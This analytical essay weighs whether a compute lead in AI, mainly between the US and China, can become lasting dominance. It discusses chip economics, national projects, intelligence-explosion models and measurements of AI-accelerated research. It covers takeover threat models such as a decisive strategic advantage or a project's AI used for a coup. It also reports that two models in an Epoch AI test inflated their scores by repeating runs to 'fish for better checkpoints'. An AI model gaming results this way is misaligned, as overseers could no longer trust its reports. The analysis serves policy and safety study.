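3. The B300 reads 8 terabytes a second from memory and the 950DT reads 4. If reading from memory is what limits the work, as it often is when a model writes text, two Huawei chips are enough, and they cost the same as one B300.

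Huawei is therefore much more competitive at running models than at training them, although Nvidia's better software probably makes its real lead larger in both.

Suppose Huawei's chips also need 2.5 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. A Chinese site that did the same work as the 1 GW data centre in Epoch AI's cost model would then cost about $27 billion a year instead of $8.5 billion. Hardware would account for $21.4 billion of that, buildings for $4 billion and electricity for $1.5 billion. The comparison is rough because not all hardware costs rise in line with chip prices. But nearly all of the difference comes from the chips, and even free electricity would save only $1.5 billion a year.

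The Chinese government could afford to subsidise a few sites like this. It could also power them, because China has enough electricity to make up for its less efficient chips. Chinese data centres would need 75 GW to match 30 GW of American ones, and 75 GW is about 6 per cent of China's generation, not much more than the share that 30 GW takes in the United States. But China could not get enough chips. Matching Nvidia's output in 2026 would take about 39 million chips from Huawei, which expects to ship 1.5 million.

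### Where companies build

For a company with access to Nvidia's chips, the choice of country matters little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100 MW data centre over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, doubled electricity prices for all twelve years by $441 million, and the loss of typical state tax breaks by $338 million.

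Their estimates of the time from approval to first operation range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. The UAE also ranks first for value, but a data centre there is worth only 3.5 per cent more than an American one. With an extra year's delay, the United States would fall from second place to fifth.

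The model leaves out China, and the 100 MW it assumes is too small for frontier training. But its results show no sign of an economic force that would draw all data centres to one country. Most of the cost is equipment that sells for similar prices everywhere, so an ordinary change in permit rules can alter the ranking of countries.

The Gulf states can build quickly because their governments can direct utilities to serve AI projects first. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi would have 5 GW of power and receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. That is about 8 per cent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise the United States not to rely too heavily on the region. They cite its ties to China, its modest power supply and Iran's strikes in March 2026, which hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE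 and damaged another in Bahrain. They estimate that if the conflict dragged on, a data centre in the UAE would be worth 7.8 per cent less than one in the United States.

Europe has more electricity than the Gulf but builds slowly. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, but had not started construction more than a year after announcing the programme. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips by December 2025. Research summarised in the Chip Briefing newsletter's *Weekly* found about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure must be incomplete, because OpenAI alone used more than that. The same research projects that Europe will reach 3.2 million by 2030, and suggests that distributed training could combine chips in different countries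 for one frontier model.

Hosting a data centre also gives a state less power than owning the company that uses it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host doesn't automatically control the models trained on its territory and still depends on foreign chips and updates. But the host can tax the site, inspect it or shut it down. They compare this leverage to that of oil exporters, and think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country some. A lead that depends on data centres in many countries is therefore harder for one state to exploit on its own.

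### A country's total and its largest project

A country with most of the world's chips may not have the largest AI project. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. But the American share was divided among many companies. Google had about 15 per cent of the world total and OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, while DeepSeek, in China, had barely 1 per cent.

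The AI Futures Project then imagines that China starts to merge its efforts in 2026 and puts two thirds of its chips, or 10 per cent of the world's compute, into one national project. It expects the leading American company to have 15 to 20 per cent by then. Although America has a fivefold advantage in chips, its leading project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, and in the scenario China stays three to six months behind. If the United States also put two thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have half of the world's compute, five times as much as China's.

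The Chinese project looks stronger on more recent figures, but American companies are growing much faster. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's total is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Without the chips rented abroad, the project would have 1.2 million, about the same as Anthropic. If OpenAI roughly triples its capacity during 2026, as some forecasters expect, it will have more than 5 million, probably more than all of China's developers together. Merging its projects can bring China close to the frontier only if it also adds chips at roughly the American rate.

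The forecast also depends on when the most important advances happen. The AI Futures Project expects them in 2027 or 2028, before Chinese chipmakers can catch up, but acknowledges that China would be in a strong position if they came in the 2030s. China's electricity could matter more by then because the country would have more chips to power.

China has shown little sign so far of merging its AI projects. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay by Alvin Graylin for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes Chinese developers as fierce commercial rivals, although the state can still direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in China and the United States, mainly disputes the belief that whoever builds AGI first wins for good. He argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors can copy each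 advance, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. Armed forces also need models that have passed their tests, and American certification can take over a year, so a lead of a few months may disappear before the military can use it.

Graylin adds that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States tightened its controls. Most measurements of open-weight models, which are largely Chinese, give a lag closer to six months. The shrinking gap also doesn't show that controls can't work, because Chinese developers had access to a great deal of restricted hardware. By ChinaTalk's count, half of China's compute was rented abroad or smuggled. The November rule will be a better test of controls, if the American government enforces it.

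Anthropic takes nearly the opposite position. Its *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress their citizens and alter the balance of power between nations. In one scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the United States locks in its lead in compute. In the other, authoritarian regimes set the rules. Jeffrey Ding calls Anthropic's position dogma in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

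Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, because Chinese developers sell cheaper substitutes for its models and the controls would make it harder for them to compete. The chip figures still support its claim that the American lead is large. But Anthropic wants the government to defend that lead, which would hardly be necessary if economies of scale were enough to preserve it.

### How a government could create a single project

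The most obvious method is to merge the developers. In December 2025 the five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, so a project that took over all of that compute would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. Much of it was serving customers, and the government would have to decide whether to cut them off.

Directing new chips to one programme could have a larger effect. Half of Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the five developers used together. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a government could build the largest project in a year or two without taking over existing data centres. It would still have to find around 10 GW of power and override companies' existing chip contracts. China's government could do the same with SMIC's output and Huawei's chips, but a year of Huawei's production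 is only about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A government may be able to bring other states and companies into a shared AI project without forcing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, with access to scarce chips as the main reason to join. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if that went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier developers. The paper compares this with leaving AI to private companies and with a national project. It ranks the national project first for security but last for avoiding conflict and misuse, since other states would have most to fear from it. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and most other counts, but last on feasibility. The rankings are the judgement of one author, Haydn Belfield,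 who presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Belfield's closest model for a joint project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost. Allies that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. CERN, the European physics laboratory, also pooled the cost of equipment that small countries could not afford, but its particle accelerators had little military value. Belfield thinks the risk of spying and theft rules out a joint project with China.

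Governments in a shared project could control it jointly. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic signature, which gives each partner a veto. Such a project could hold most of the world's AI capability without any single member being able to use it against the others. But if the United States controlled the chips and could exclude its partners, the project would effectively be American, even though the partners had paid into it.

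Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser arrangement in which democracies would build data centres in one another's territory, speed up each other's permits and share safety research, while their companies continued to compete. Together, the United States, its main allies and India generate more electricity than China and nearly three times as much as the United States alone. That coalition could outbuild China and still contain several frontier developers.

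The allies also have some power to insist on fair terms. America's lead in chips depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, and it would not last long if these countries stopped cooperating.

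## Whether a lead in compute can grow into lasting dominance

Premise 5 of the argument from scale is that the leader can turn its lead into a position nobody can challenge, and can do so before anyone stops it. A lead is not dominance if other countries can end it by withholding machines or memory.

### Market share and the power to overrule others

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. An AI project has one if its technology and other advantages would let it take complete control of the world, even if it chooses not to.

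Market share doesn't measure a company's power over governments, since a company can dominate its market and still have to obey a court, as Alcoa did. A decisive strategic advantage doesn't require customers either, because a company could gain one by keeping an extremely capable model for its own use. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026, about $65 billion, was less than a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces each year. To overrule a government, a developer would need new weapons, control over computer systems the state depends on, or the support of officials and soldiers. Taking over one state from the inside might need much less capability than defeating every state from the outside. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) mentions the risk that the heads of a leading project could use its AI to stage a coup.

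Bostrom thought a leading project's chance of dominance would depend on how long AI takes to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, compared with the usual gap between competitors. The first project would finish before the second begins if the transition takes days, but several would go through it together if it takes years. Davidson and colleagues now consider a transition of hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They expect it to last months even on very aggressive assumptions. Leading developers are also months apart, so Bostrom's comparison doesn't show whether the leader would finish before its rivals begin.

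### How a lead could feed on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Korinek and Vipra apply this reasoning to competition. The developer with the best model can use it to speed up research on the next one, so a small lead may widen.

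METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested the first step of this argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear score, but it suggests that a developer with a better model can get more out of each researcher.

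To see when this advantage would compound, suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems do all of its research.

1. Let A be software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run.
2. Research also needs experiments. Its speed is proportional to L^α × K^(1−α), where L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. If α is 1, labour can fully replace experiments. If α is 0, experiments alone set the pace.
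3. Good ideas become harder to find. If doubling the research effort produces r doublings of efficiency, each new doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
4. Each doubling of A also makes research 2^α times faster, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long.

Progress therefore speeds up if αr is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The table shows the case where r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months. The last column compares the leader with a rival that goes through the same steps six months later.

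| α | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% less time than the last | 10 months | 390 times |
| 0.6 | 7% less | 22 months | 11 times |
| 0.5 | The same | 30 months | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 15% more | 61 months | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 41% more | 225 months | 1.05 times |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement, which Davidson and colleagues equate with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first row is an upper limit because it ignores the time needed to train each new model.

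The rival is six months behind in every row. Open-weight models have stayed roughly half a year behind the frontier for some time. If progress accelerated, the same lag could mean a far larger difference in capability, but the difference could also shrink to almost nothing.

Suppose a rival starts level with the leader but has half as many chips. It can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments, so each step takes it twice as long. In the first row, the rival has not completed its second doubling when the leader completes its tenth. In the last row, the leader ends up just under four times as efficient as the rival, and the gap never exceeds a factor of four however long the two continue. A strict need for experiments would therefore make compute valuable but stop a lead in compute from growing without limit.

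Copying would help the rival in every row. If it could always learn the leader's methods within six months, its software would never fall further behind than the last column shows, even with half the chips.

### Whether research can speed up without more chips

Much of the disagreement about runaway leads is over α. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and the other half waiting for experiments. An AI system that writes the code instantly can at most double the researcher's output. After that, only more chips or faster experiments would help.

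People who expect a runaway lead reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them well and learn more from each. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. But the advantages of some methods appear only at large scale, as seems to have been true of the transformer, so a developer may still need frontier-sized experiments to find out what works in a frontier model.

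Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a middle position. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which had just estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
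2. If labour and experiments matter about equally (α = 0.5), research speed rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold productivity gain from the company's internal models. This fits Cotra's estimate, but it is weak evidence because it rests on people's impressions of their own productivity. The second step also relies on an assumption that critics dispute. If α were 0.3, labour would have to be 10 to 39 times as productive to explain the same progress, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

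Estimates of r, the other half of the condition, vary just as much. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that doubling research inputs gave 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several areas of AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the effect of thinking alone, which corresponds to αr. Their central estimate is 1.2, just enough for acceleration, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6. These ranges are too wide to show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

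*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tests agents that take a project from an idea to a finished paper, and concludes that compute is not their bottleneck. But these agents fail for other reasons before a shortage of chips would limit them, and such a shortage might soon limit better agents.

The distinction between labour and compute can also mislead, because AI researchers run on chips. A developer that replaces people with AI has to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though running its own models costs OpenAI less. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Research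 once depended mainly on hiring, so a small company could compete by hiring a few brilliant people. As research comes to depend on running models, a lead in compute also becomes a lead in research labour.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or build more of them with the help of robots. The table gives their estimates for each loop by itself.

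| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Number of chips | Years to build factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy available on Earth |

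Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. They call these estimates very rough and exclude regulation and conflict from them. The physical loops are slower but more likely to sustain themselves. If robots could build robots, factories and power stations, twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in their design would make growth faster still. Software research is less certain to sustain itself because it may run out of good ideas.

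The software loop is the most dangerous one for the balance of power because a single company can run it with its own chips, algorithms and AI researchers, without needing anyone else's agreement. Davidson and colleagues expect it to start first, most likely in the United States, and think it could concentrate power in one country or even one company if the leader pulled far enough ahead.

Better chips require the cooperation of firms such as TSMC and ASML, so the second loop would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands a share of the power. The third loop also requires mines, construction companies and a lot of electricity. It would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, and Davidson and colleagues name China and Saudi Arabia as examples.

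Economies of scale therefore both support and weaken premise 5. Expensive factories and scarce power keep newcomers out, but they also slow a leader that has run out of software improvements. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls. The leader would have a model one generation ahead of everyone else's, but would need more chips to go further. Its chip suppliers could raise their prices or insist on serving its rivals too.

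In another of their scenarios, software improves a millionfold or more before it slows, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. The leader would then get through the physical stages before others could use them as leverage. In the first row of the model's table, software improves a thousandfold in ten months, less than half the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for building a data centre in the fastest country they studied. Limits on construction can't restrain a software explosion that ends before the next data centre opens, but they would matter much more in the 30-month case.

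### How much AI speeds up research now

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR used internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

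The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear once one includes the models Anthropic has not made public.

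METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a very low α at present, but compute shortages could still appear as AI takes over more of the work. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because of METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The most bullish forecaster had previously given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

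OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate roughly doubled in seven months for shorter tasks and rose even faster for longer ones. Depending on the task, it ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These are real tasks from a frontier developer, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. A project also consists of many tasks. At a success rate of 46 per cent, an agent would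 complete five in a row only 2 per cent of the time, so people still have to find and fix the failures.

Under more controlled conditions, METR measures time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, on many tasks that skilled people have also done. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

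Models do much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes similar judgement, and a wrong choice can waste months of compute.

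Everyday research is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that agents handle inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's trend. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. OpenAI's agents failed slightly more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, according to its own figures. Time horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined work, but a poor guide to how much of a research job it can take over.

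In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could invent a better method for the later stages of training. Each model started with a strong existing method and had 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

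Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such agents would need people to check everything the agents reported. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but neither fully matched its results, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

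The test covers only one invention, and it sets a high bar for the models because Epoch AI chose a human paper that had succeeded, when most human attempts to improve on a strong method also fail. Epoch AI also tested the models working alone. AI can double a laboratory's pace by doing the routine parts of its researchers' work without being able to replace any of them, so Epoch AI's result and METR's can both be right.

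Premise 5 depends less on how fast research goes than on whether one developer speeds up more than the others. OpenAI also reports rapid gains from its agents, and several companies can buy or build tools of similar quality. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The feedback seems to be real, but so far it has helped the leading developers advance together.

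### Theft, coalitions and governments

If the leader's advantage came from software, a rival could close much of the gap at once by stealing its model or research methods. Suppose the leader's software had become a thousand times as efficient. A thief with a hundredth of the leader's chips could then do ten times as much as the leader could before the improvement. But the leader would still have a hundred times as many chips as the thief, and it would immediately start pulling ahead again. Theft therefore works best when the leader's progress is slowing or the thief can steal repeatedly.

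Leaks of ideas work the same way, but more slowly. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use what it knows.

Rivals could also pool their resources. In December 2025 the other four large American developers together used about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. If one company began to pull far ahead, a merger or shared research programme could give its rivals more AI researchers than the leader had. But they would have to notice the lead in time, trust one another with their best methods and persuade antitrust authorities to allow the arrangement. They would have little warning if the leader kept its strongest model secret. Chipmakers and memory producers could act sooner by refusing the leader's new orders, although the leader could still use the chips it already had.

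A government could seize the leading company, but like a state-led merger, this would hand the lead to the state and leave other countries in the same danger. Officials would also have to know what was happening before they could intervene. Much of the relevant evidence was not public in November 2026. Mowshowitz, for example, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment.

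### Leaders that choose to slow down

The leader may also decide not to press its advantage. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly interrupts the feedback loop.

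A six-week pause would use up a quarter of a six-month lead. If efficiency doubled every three months and the rival carried on as before, the leader's advantage would fall from 4 times to 2.8 times. A late pause would set the leader back further than an early one, because each week would contain more progress. Any rival less than six weeks behind would overtake the leader.

Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, though, and the delay may have had little effect on the industry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international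 agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Both positions treat a narrow lead as a constraint on the leading developer. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that constraint, but nobody else could make it hold back.
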